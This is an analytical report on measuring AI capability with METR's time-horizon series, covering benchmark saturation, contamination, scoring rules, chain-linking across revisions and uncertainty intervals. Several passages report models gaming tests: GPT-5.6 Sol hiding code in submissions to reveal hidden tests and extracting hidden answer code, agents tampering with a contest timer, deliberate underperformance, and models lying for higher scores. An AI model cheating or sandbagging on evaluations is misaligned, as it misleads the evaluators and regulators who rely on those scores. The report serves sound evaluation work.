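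METR's enlarged suite of January 2026 has 228 tasks, but only five of them take a person 16 hours or more and none takes over 30. Suppose that all five take 20 hours and that a model's curve has a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier examples. If the five results are independent, METR's formula gives these chances:

| True horizon | Chance of passing one 20-hour task | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|
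| 5 hours | 30% | 0.3% |
| 20 hours | 50% | 3% |
| 60 hours | 66% | 12% |
| 200 hours | 80% | 33% |
| 1,000 hours | 91% | 63% |

A model that passes all five almost certainly has a horizon well above 5 hours, but that horizon could be 60 hours or 1,000. The test therefore gives only a lower bound, which is why METR lists Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its chart in May, only as "at least 16 hours".

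The readings become erratic some time before that point. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Statistical choices also start to matter more. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

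The same METR analysis also recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon after changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and with so few long tasks to constrain it, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. An official comparing the two newest models could therefore be seeing a difference in how often they fail easy tasks.

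### How long hard tests have lasted

Some recent benchmarks have barely reached the lower end of the one to three years that Epoch AI expects them to last.

| Test | Early best score | Late best score | Why it stopped being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.9% in 2020 | 88–93% since 2024 | Scores bunched up near the ceiling set by faulty questions |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.4% around the start of 2024 | About 72% a year later | Faulty scoring, and models had seen some of the problems |
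| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 | Models solved all of it |
| METR's enlarged suite | 5.3 hours in January 2026 | At least 16 hours in May 2026 | Too few tasks long enough to defeat the best model |

The two SWE-bench Verified scores come from TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*. The FrontierMath scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The 5% score was on the original set of 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43, after finding errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43, and then the last one. The two FrontierMath scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but a correction of that size could not account for most of the gap between them.

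Whether a test has become too easy to measure further progress can also depend on the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 gives models unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions. In July, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a scaffold built around OpenAI's own features and 62.7% with the neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A regulator who relied on the 99.9% score would look for a new test, even though better models could still improve on the 62.7% score.

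### When the answers are in the training data

SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed to contamination because its problems are real bugs from public software projects, and the fixes are online. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also looked closely at the 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138 had flawed test cases that marked correct solutions as wrong, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

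That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, and the two faults probably made each other worse. A model that has never seen a flawed problem can pass only if its code happens to match what the test cases check for, while a model that remembers the accepted fix has a much better chance. A gain of a few points near the top of the scale could therefore come entirely from better memory.

Testers have several ways to look for contamination, and METR (2026) tried most of them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where every record is online with its code. METR first had AI agents try to improve on a record from November 2024. When it then asked the models about later records, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could both name several. Opus 4.7 had also written in the run logs that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". GPT-5.5 never mentioned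 remembering anything, but some of its ideas closely matched later records, and METR found it hard to prove that those ideas did not come from memory.

METR set those runs aside and started again from a record from March 2026, which was later than the training data of every model except Opus 4.8. When METR repeated its questions, no model named a later record. Using a record newer than the training data is better protection than questioning the models, because a model can reproduce an idea without being able to identify its source. But this protection doesn't last long for a fixed test, since each new model has more recent training data than the last.

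Evaluators can compare a model's results on public and private tasks without its cooperation. In METR's enlarged suite, 34 of the 228 tasks have public statements and solutions. Leaving them out changes most models' time horizons by only 5–10%, and some models' horizons get longer. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR doubts that contamination explains this drop. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks that affected the result. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, the machine-learning research problems. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. These tasks involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work elsewhere too. METR's author therefore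 suspects that the case mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

I find that explanation plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so leaving out the public tasks also leaves out a whole type of work. The designers of a series could avoid this by writing tasks in similar pairs, publishing one of each pair at random and keeping the other secret. A gap in scores between the two halves would be hard to attribute to differences in subject matter.

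Witkin thinks the problem is much larger than METR acknowledges. He claims that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original suite carried some risk of contamination, and that models' training data could contain solutions to about a third. METR counts public solutions for 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the new suite, or 18%. Most models do about as well without the public tasks, which is some evidence against a large effect, but this comparison would miss any solutions that leaked without METR's knowledge.

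### What to do with a model that cheats

Contaminated models pass tasks by remembering the answer, but a capable agent can also find the answer during the test. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In METR's June tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its standard scaffold. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

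METR (2026) worked out the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 24. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about 16 months of progress. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied to conclude that Sol was not far beyond its rivals.

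All three rules bias the result. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which is sometimes false. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as some of the most informative ones. Models may well cheat more on tasks they find hard, which would leave the easier tasks in the sample.

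METR's standard rule is a sensible choice for the headline figure because it never rewards cheating. But it may understate the capability of a model that cheats, which is the wrong direction of error for a safety regulator. Transformer points out that under this rule, Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. If a law tied a duty to a horizon of 16 hours, a company could avoid that duty because its model cheated on the test.

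The producer of a series should therefore write down its rule before it tests the next model. The rule should define cheating with examples, name who reviews suspicious runs, and fix the wording of the instructions, because METR believes that prompts affect how often models cheat. It should also require the producer to publish the cheating rate and the horizon with cheating counted as success. If that horizon is more than, say, twice the headline figure, as it was by a wide margin for Sol, the producer should publish a range instead of a single value, repair the tasks the model exploited, and retest the model.

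Publishing the rate matters because models differ widely in how often they cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in 25 scenarios tested by the security company Gray Swan, rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scenarios are not METR's tasks, so the rates can't be assumed to hold there. But if the differences are similar on a capability test, the scoring rule could change which of two models ranks higher.

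No scoring rule helps when a model fails on purpose, because a deliberate failure looks the same as a genuine one in the results. Only the record of the run can reveal it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that models may underperform deliberately and describes better automated monitors that look for this as well as cheating.

### Keeping a test alive

The obvious remedy for saturation is for the producer to write a reserve of harder tasks early and add them as models approach them. Lee suggested tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours and thought they would extend the life of METR's test by at least a couple of years. At the latest pace, models would go from 16 hours to 160 in only about one year. To last two years, the reserve would have to reach about 1,600 hours, most of a working year for one person. METR can't time people on many tasks that long, and Kinniment and colleagues, who moved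 the series to much longer tasks in November, will face the same problem.

Writing the tasks is also hard. METR and Epoch AI built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but models partly saturated it while it was in development. It was also less representative than METR's existing tasks. A task that takes a person weeks may still be easy for a model, and designers often don't find out until they test it.

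Keeping tasks private protects against contamination, but testing a closed model means sending them to its developer's servers, so secrecy depends partly on the developer's promises. Secrecy also doesn't stop developers from training on similar problems, as Goel warned in *How to game the METR plot*. And it keeps outsiders from checking the tasks, though the errors in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath suggest that benchmark tasks often need checking.

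Rotating tasks is a compromise between keeping them secret and publishing them. The producer regularly replaces part of the suite and publishes the retired tasks, so outsiders can inspect them once training on them no longer does any harm. Replacing a third of METR's suite twice a year would take about 150 new tasks annually. If timing each task took as much work as in the original suite, METR would need around 2,300 hours of skilled labour, or $115,000 at its minimum rate of $50 an hour. The real cost would be higher, because the new tasks would be longer and METR would also have to pay people to write them. Each change of tasks could also make results harder to compare with those from earlier years.

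A published retirement rule takes almost no effort to write, and it would have helped in several of these cases. OpenAI declared SWE-bench Verified useless as a measure of coding ability in February 2026, but Epoch AI didn't rate the benchmark "Flawed" until September. METR added its warning about readings above 16 hours on the same day as the first model that needed it. A rule could let METR report a horizon as a single value only when the suite has at least ten longer tasks, and require "at least" in front of any higher horizon. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and five that take 16 or more, so the limit would lie between eight and 16 hours. Such a rule could well have turned Opus 4.6's 12 hours into a lower bound. The producers of a famous chart may not like that, because they would lose the single value when interest in it is highest.

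### A scale without a top

Some tasks can't saturate in the usual way because they have no final answer. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to reduce the training time, which fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, and any further reduction counts. METR turned this into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones.

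METR first estimated the cost of human progress. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind every recent record. The answer was about 16 hours of work for each 1% cut in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. If $g(E)$ is the percentage improvement that an agent achieves after spending $E$ dollars, the expenditure horizon $E^*$ is the point where

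$$g(E^*) = \frac{E^*}{2{,}500}.$$

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, to cover both the model and the chips for its experiments, and let them work for up to five days. Because the apparent gains were noisy, METR reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing. GPT-5.5 had cut the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, which gave them horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. The $3,300 would pay a person for about 22 hours. Contributors had put in an estimated $250,000 of labour over two years, so the agents' share is tiny. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR left out the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5, and that the measure covers only agents working alone, while most researchers work with AI.

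The scale seems able to separate newer models. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a variant of the contest. It reports that Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of a fixed gap, Opus 5 closed 54% and Opus 4.8 closed 39%, though all three might have passed a pass/fail test.

The dollar figures are much less solid. Nobody knows exactly how long the contributors worked, and METR tried other assumptions about the cost of human progress:

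| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Under the lowest-cost assumption, the two models even swap ranks. METR argues that having some yardstick is still useful and that the ranking roughly holds. A regulator could keep the human cost fixed from year to year and track the change, but should not treat the dollar figures as the value of the work.

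Agents also tried to cheat on earlier versions of this test, so METR had to take the timer and the final check out of their control. Even then, some of their improvements were tricks that worked only for this exact target, and the contest's maintainer would have rejected them. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, though he called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs".

The expenditure horizon will stop working if agents' returns stop diminishing faster than people's, because the two curves will never cross. METR would then have to compare the cost of each 1% improvement instead, which it could do on the same contest. The contest may become unusable before that happens. Its starting point has to be recent enough that models haven't learned the later records, but old enough that agents haven't already found the easy improvements. An AI had already produced at least one record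 before METR's starting point.

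## Changing the method without losing the trend

Replacing saturated or leaked tasks makes a test work again, but the new results come from a slightly different measure than the old ones. METR changed its time horizon series three times in 2026. It enlarged the task suite and switched software in January, corrected its statistics in March, and moved to far longer tasks in November.

Measuring tasks by human working time should make such changes easy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody can draw a single line through the scores on successive benchmarks, because each benchmark measures something different, whereas METR places every task on one scale of human hours. In theory, METR can add any task whose human time it knows without changing what the hours mean. The January revision, version 1.1, tested this idea, which held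 only roughly.

### New tasks and new software

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could cheat too easily. Of the 170 old tasks, 102 are unchanged, and they make up 45% of the new suite of 228. METR attributes the changed trend partly to the lack of a strict rule for which tasks to include.

Because METR moved to the Inspect software at the same time, it ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software to tell the two changes apart. These are their 50% horizons in minutes:

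| | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 23% with the old software and by 53% with the new software. Some of this difference is noise, and METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the revisions. Outsiders could not have checked that conclusion if METR had published only the first and last columns.

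### One factor for all models

The standard way to join two versions of a series is linking. The producer measures some models with both versions and uses them to convert the old values of the other models:

$$\text{linked value} = \text{old value} \times \frac{\text{new value of a link model}}{\text{old value of the same model}}$$

METR did not re-run 19 of the 33 models in January, including xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4's old horizon was 109 minutes. The last column below shows that figure converted with each of seven possible link models.

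| Link model | Old (minutes) | New (minutes) | Ratio | Grok 4, linked (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 | 71 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 | 117 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 | 128 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 | 140 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 | 169 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 | 121 |

Grok 4's horizon ranges from 46 to 169 minutes, depending on the link model. Averaging hides large changes to individual horizons. The geometric mean of the seven ratios is 0.96, close to no change, even though the revision more than halved one horizon and lengthened another by half.

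The ratios are low for weak models and mostly above 1 for strong ones, so the conversion has to depend on the horizon. A straight line through the logarithms of the seven pairs gives, in minutes,

$$\text{new} \approx 0.35 \times \text{old}^{1.26}.$$

The formula shortens horizons below about an hour and lengthens those above. It gives 128 minutes for Grok 4. It is still far off for some models, giving 439 minutes for Opus 4.5 where METR measured 320. It is therefore good enough to describe how the series moved, but too rough to decide whether a particular company's model has passed a limit.

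The exponent also explains the changed trend. If horizons on the new suite grow as the 1.26th power of those on the old one, each doubling on the old suite corresponds to 1.26 doublings on the new one, and the doubling time falls by the same factor. METR's old figure for models since 2023 was 165 days, and 165 ÷ 1.26 is 131, which is what METR got on the new suite. The match is closer than one should expect from seven pairs, since METR fitted the two trends to somewhat different sets of models. But it shows why multiplying the old horizons by a single factor can't join the two versions, since that would leave the slope unchanged.

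The horizons of the GPT-4 models may have moved so far because they lie between 3 and 9 minutes, a range where Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with human time. The 57% drop in GPT-4's horizon is therefore probably a much smaller loss of measured ability than it sounds.

Some comparisons still hold after the revision. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one, but in both versions the pace since 2024 is about 1.5 times the pace since 2023. An official who compares figures within either version will therefore see that growth sped up.

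Readers easily confuse a change in the trend with a change in the test. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post written after the release, leads with the claim that models now improve about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR's old suite already showed tenfold growth since 2024, equivalent to a doubling time of 109 days. The new suite shows about 17-fold growth. The acceleration was therefore already in the old data, and the increase from 10 to 17 came from changing the test.

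### The March correction

The second change left the tasks alone. To fit each model's curve, a program looks for the horizon and the slope $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Until 3 March, as METR explains, the program was actually maximising

$$10 \times (\text{fit to the results}) - \beta^2.$$

The regularisation term penalises steep curves. It made every curve a little too shallow, which lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. As a result, growth in METR's series looked slightly too fast.

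The resulting cut of up to 20% in recent horizons is about a third of a doubling. The new suite shows about six and a half doublings from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, so the cut changed the doubling time by only around 5%. It matters more for a single reading. Joel Becker told Lee that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 14.5 hours, while *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written two days after the correction, gave about 12. That 17% drop is what the correction would produce.

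Because only the arithmetic had changed, METR could recalculate every model's horizon from stored results without any linking, even for models that nobody can run any more. METR may well change its formula again, which is a strong reason to store every run and not just the final scores. Its analyst tried eleven alternatives, and the one that best predicted held-out tasks gives all models the same slope. By that method, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of a little over 8 hours, another 30% lower.

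A change in how METR counts human time would also be fairly harmless to the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the series with different ways of handling the human attempts used to time the tasks. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying the earlier horizons by a single factor would therefore nearly put them on the new scale. But the doubling time itself could be wrong if there is a bias that grows with task difficulty, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

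### Shared questions, and the reading scores of 1986

Examiners faced the same problem long before AI. They write a new exam each year, because last year's has leaked, and then have to say whether this year's pupils are better. They usually use common-item equating, in which the two exams share some questions. Suppose this year's class gets 75% of the shared questions right and last year's got 60%. This year's class is stronger, so if its total score is the same as last year's, the rest of the new exam must be harder, and examiners can calculate by how much.

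METR's two suites share 102 unchanged tasks, so METR could use the same method. Each model's results on the shared tasks would place it on a common scale of ability, and its results on the new tasks would then show how hard those tasks are. Item-response theory, which Epoch AI uses for its index, does both steps at once. Another 13 tasks changed only in their estimated human time, so models' passes and failures on them are also comparable. The method is weakest on the longest tasks, where officials want to compare the newest models, because the old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

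Shared questions are also useful only if they are equally hard in both tests. Contamination breaks this condition because leaked tasks get easier over time. A seemingly trivial change can break it too, as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, found in 1986. The average reading score of 17-year-olds fell from 289 in 1984 to about 277, after moving by less than four points in the thirteen years before 1984. Nine-year-olds also did worse, while 13-year-olds hardly changed, and nobody could think of anything in the schools that would explain these results.

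The Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment, had kept many of the same reading questions in 1986 but changed their order and the time limits, and had put them in booklets with mathematics and science instead of writing. In 1988 it gave the 1984 booklets to one random group of pupils and the 1986 booklets to another. The 17-year-olds with the 1984 booklets averaged about 290, and the comparison showed that much of the 1986 fall in scores had come from the change in booklets. NAEP left 1986 out of its reading trend. Albert Beaton, one of the statisticians who investigated, concluded that when measuring change, you should not change the measure.

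If METR had followed Beaton's rule literally, it would have been left with a saturated test. The 1988 experiment offers a more useful lesson, though it came two years late. For AI agents, the equivalent of the test booklet is everything around the task, including the prompt, the tools and the limit on time or tokens. METR's move to Inspect changed some of this, and GPT-4o's measured time horizon fell by a third on identical tasks.

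### Chain-linking

Price statisticians can't keep the measure fixed at all, because people stop buying video recorders and start buying phones. They use chain-linking. For each year they work out how much the price of that year's basket of goods rose, and then multiply the yearly changes:

$$I_{2026} = I_{2024} \times \frac{\text{2024 basket at 2025 prices}}{\text{2024 basket at 2024 prices}} \times \frac{\text{2025 basket at 2026 prices}}{\text{2025 basket at 2025 prices}}$$

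A chain-linked price index calculates price growth in each period from a single basket of goods. A capability series would likewise measure the growth from one model to the next on a single version of the test. For example, the old suite could measure growth up to GPT-5, and the new suite growth after it.

A chained series is only as accurate as its links. On the new suite, Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times GPT-5's. Multiplying GPT-5's old-suite horizon of 138 minutes by that ratio gives an estimate of 206 minutes for Opus 4.5, but METR measured 289 on the old suite. Linking at o3 gives 249 minutes, and linking at Opus 4 gives 272. The geometric mean of the three estimates is 241, which is still 17% too low. Any such error carries into every later value. If a series goes through four revisions, each with an independent error of about 20%, the typical error after the fourth is about 44%. If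 all four errors are in the same direction, the series is off by about a factor of two.

A chain-linked horizon also no longer matches the number of hours measured on any actual suite. This is acceptable for tracking a growth rate, but it makes the horizon a poor basis for a limit of, say, 16 hours, because nobody could run a test to confirm that a model had reached it.

### Death certificates don't expire

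In 1999 the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) for classifying causes of death. To prepare, the National Center for Health Statistics had reclassified about 1.85 million deaths from 1996 under the new rules. For each cause, it then divided the new count by the old and could use the ratio to convert counts from earlier years.

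| Cause | Ratio, new to old | Deaths in 1998, old rules | Deaths in 1998, linked | Deaths in 1999, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.698 | 91,871 | about 64,100 | 63,730 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.554 | 22,725 | about 35,300 | 44,536 |

Without the ratios, deaths from influenza and pneumonia appear to fall by 31% in a year, and deaths from Alzheimer's appear to almost double. With the ratios applied, influenza and pneumonia deaths fell by less than 1% and Alzheimer's deaths rose by 26%. The new rules more often treated pneumonia as the consequence of another illness, and they counted as Alzheimer's some deaths previously recorded under another kind of dementia. The ratio for cancer was about 1.007, so the new rules barely changed the count. As with METR's models, a single factor for all causes would have been useless, so the office published one for each cause.

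It could do this because death certificates from 1996 still existed in 1999. An AI model may not stay available that long, because companies withdraw old models when they no longer want to pay for running them, and outsiders then can't measure them with a new test. METR lists this among its reasons for re-running only 14 of 33 models. Two of the 14, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, were about to become unavailable and Inspect was not yet ready, so METR ran the new tasks on them with the old software.

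METR did not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite because the scaffold would have needed significant changes. It kept their old values and fitted one line through the old and new measurements together. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though the points fit the line slightly less well. Reusing old values is probably harmless for the earliest models, because their horizons depend on tasks that take people seconds, and both suites have 66 of those. It would have been a bad idea for GPT-4, because the revision roughly halved its horizon.

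When a company retires a model, it can also remove a way to link today's test to a future one, and the loss may go unnoticed because nobody has written the future test yet. Evaluators can rescore saved runs if the formula changes, but those runs don't help when the tasks change, because a retired model can't attempt new ones.

### Version 2

The November revision by Kinniment and colleagues changes the method much more than the January one did, because its tasks are far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The results are still given in hours, but they increasingly depend on the judgement of the people who estimate those times.

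The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is easy to misread without a stated version. It looks like a slight acceleration compared with the "four months" that Newsroom America gives for the original chart, but like a slowdown of a fifth compared with METR's January figure of 89 days since 2024. The pace may not have changed at all, because the tasks changed and the figures may not cover the same years. Settling the question requires models measured on both suites.

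Few models make good links, because a link model needs a reliable estimate on both tests. That rules out Claude Mythos Preview, whose result of "at least 16 hours" is only a lower bound and can't be used in a ratio. It nearly rules out Opus 4.6, whose interval on version 1.1 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Models much weaker than GPT-5 would fail almost all of the new long tasks. The best links are models with time horizons between about one and eight hours on the old test. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the frontier passes through that range in about 11 months. By the time version 1.1 was saturated, the best models were already past that range, and the producer had to go back to older ones while their developers still offered them.

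METR's judgement tasks can't be added to the horizon series. A year ago, METR's staff rated the tests that models designed as "clearly below the bar", and they now rate those of Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". These grades rank the tests but don't measure how much they differ, and Faisal reports that there are too few such tasks to predict how fast models will improve.

They start a separate series, and the graders are its weak point. METR's staff see more and better AI-written designs each year, so their standards may rise without anyone intending it. METR could check this with little extra work by keeping this year's designs and mixing them, unmarked, into next year's batch. If the same design gets a lower grade the second time, the drop comes from the graders, not the models.

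### A procedure for the next revision

METR has done more of this than most producers of AI measurements. It published old and new values side by side, tested the software separately and put the raw data online. A series with legal or political weight needs the same steps as a fixed routine:

1. Start early. The replacement has to be ready while the best models still fail a good part of the old test. With a ceiling of 16 hours, a producer that begins when the frontier reaches 4 hours has two doublings left, or about seven months.

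2. Fix the mix of tasks before writing them. A rule might set the share of each length and each kind of work. New tasks would then differ from old ones as little as possible, except for the longer lengths that are the point of the revision.

3. Run an overlap period. For at least six months, every new model takes both tests. The producer also re-runs about eight older models, spread over the whole range, since two models of similar strength can't reveal a changed slope. At one to two weeks of work per model, the older ones alone cost two to four months, which is a large bill for a small organisation. Developers should have to give notice before they withdraw any of the eight.

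4. Change one thing at a time. If the tasks and the software have to change together, a few models should run in all four combinations, as METR's three did. Had the Educational Testing Service run its 1988 experiment in 1986, it could have explained the fall in reading scores when it published them.

5. Publish both versions for the whole overlap, with the ratio for every link model and not just an average. The trend should appear once per version. If the two trends differ by more than the link models can explain, the producer should report a range.

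6. Give every set of numbers a version label, corrections included. In August METR's tracker still listed only versions 1.0 and 1.1, although the March correction had changed the values under the second label. A quotation of "version 1.1" can therefore refer to Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours or at 12. Calling the corrected numbers 1.1.1 would have avoided this.

7. Keep every vintage, meaning the complete series as it stood on a given date. Cotra predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Two weeks later METR changed the suite, in March the formula, and in November the suite again. Anyone who wants to score her forecast, or to ask whether a regulator acted reasonably on what it knew in February, has to be able to download the numbers as they were then.

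## Reporting how uncertain each number is

The right version label shows which test produced a number, but not how far off the number may be. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. On Twitter, METR's staff urged people not to read too much into the estimate. Lee quotes David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

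An interval that wide looks as if it must cover every doubt, but it covers only two.

### What can be wrong with a score

METR's tasks may suit a model by chance, or the model may have been lucky in its runs. The human times may be wrong, the fitted curve may have the wrong shape, and the tester may have given the model poor tools. The error sizes below are for recent models. All but two come from METR's March 2026 analysis. The figure for systematic errors comes from ErnestScribbler's November reanalysis, and the entry on repeated runs is based on Fithian and Nguyen's finding that most sets of runs are unanimous.

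| Source of error | In METR's interval? | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Yes | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Luck in repeated runs | Yes | Small, since most runs on the same task end the same way |
| Shape of the fitted curve | No | About 1.5-fold at 50% success, 2-fold at 80% |
| Random errors in human times | No | Correcting them might cut the 50% horizon by 30%, or by anything from 0 to 60% |
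| Systematic error in human times | No | 2.3-fold either way |
| Scaffold and effort | No | Unknown |

Statistics can't reveal the last kind of error, because a bad scaffold just makes the model fail more often. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, show how much a scaffold can matter on some tests. This error mostly makes scores too low, because a tester can easily fail to draw out an ability but can hardly draw out one that the model lacks, unless the model cheats. As far as the scaffold is concerned, a safety regulator should therefore treat any score as closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

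### How the bootstrap works

METR calculates its interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, in which a program builds substitute task suites from the existing one to simulate what would have happened if METR had written different tasks. The 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, with one to 20 tasks in each.

1. Draw 80 families at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some come up two or three times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
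2. Within each of these families, draw tasks in the same way, as many as the family contains.
3. For each of these tasks, draw from the model's attempts in the same way. A task with five passes in eight runs may now show four passes, or seven.
4. Fit the curve to this made-up set of results and note the horizon.
5. Repeat this a thousand times or more and sort the horizons. The 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

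The program draws whole families of tasks because tasks in the same family resemble each other. If a model is good at one kind of puzzle and passes all 20 examples, those passes are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. Drawing tasks individually would therefore make the interval too narrow.

Repeated runs are redundant for the same reason. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs on the same task, $n$ runs are worth

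$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, eight runs are worth 1.2 independent runs, and so are six. A producer that wants a narrower interval should therefore spend its money on new tasks before more runs.

The bootstrap also explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, extending a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and a factor of 5.5 above it. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, and one random draw may include two of them while another includes nine, counting repeats. When a draw leaves out the long tasks that the model failed, little remains to keep the fitted curve low, and the estimated horizon rises past 30 hours, the length of the longest task.

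But every resampled suite uses METR's tasks, task lengths and scaffold, and the same formula for the curve. If the human testers were slow, their slow times affect every resample. The bootstrap also can't add kinds of work that the suite lacks, so it doesn't account for any of the gap between test and office that Naam describes, which is 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

### The curve and the human times

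To see how much the formula matters, METR's analyst fitted Opus 4.6's results in many other ways. One version capped the success rate at 99.5%, because even people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. Others used curves that fall more gently at the ends, or dropped the formula and averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

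METR found that estimates from other reasonable modeling choices generally stay inside its intervals, but Fithian and Nguyen's estimates for some AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall outside METR's 95% intervals. These findings are compatible because the newest models have intervals so wide that almost any curve fits inside them. The intervals for older models are narrower, so they can be the most misleading when the curve is wrong.

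Of the sources of uncertainty, METR's analyst was least sure about the human times. METR typically had about four people attempt each task, and for 29% of tasks it used an expert's estimate because the timings were missing or unusable. By comparing successful attempts at the same task, the analyst estimated that 80% of single timings lie within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length. For lengths that a researcher estimated without a timing, the factor is 4. If four people succeed, the geometric mean of their times has half the error of a single timing on a logarithmic scale, and 80% of such means lie within about a factor of 1.6 of the true length.

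Random errors make some recorded task lengths too long and others too short, but these errors don't cancel at the top of the scale. Tasks end up with the longest recorded times partly because their testers happened to be slow or their estimator guessed high, so most of these tasks are probably shorter than recorded. A model that passes them therefore gets too much credit.

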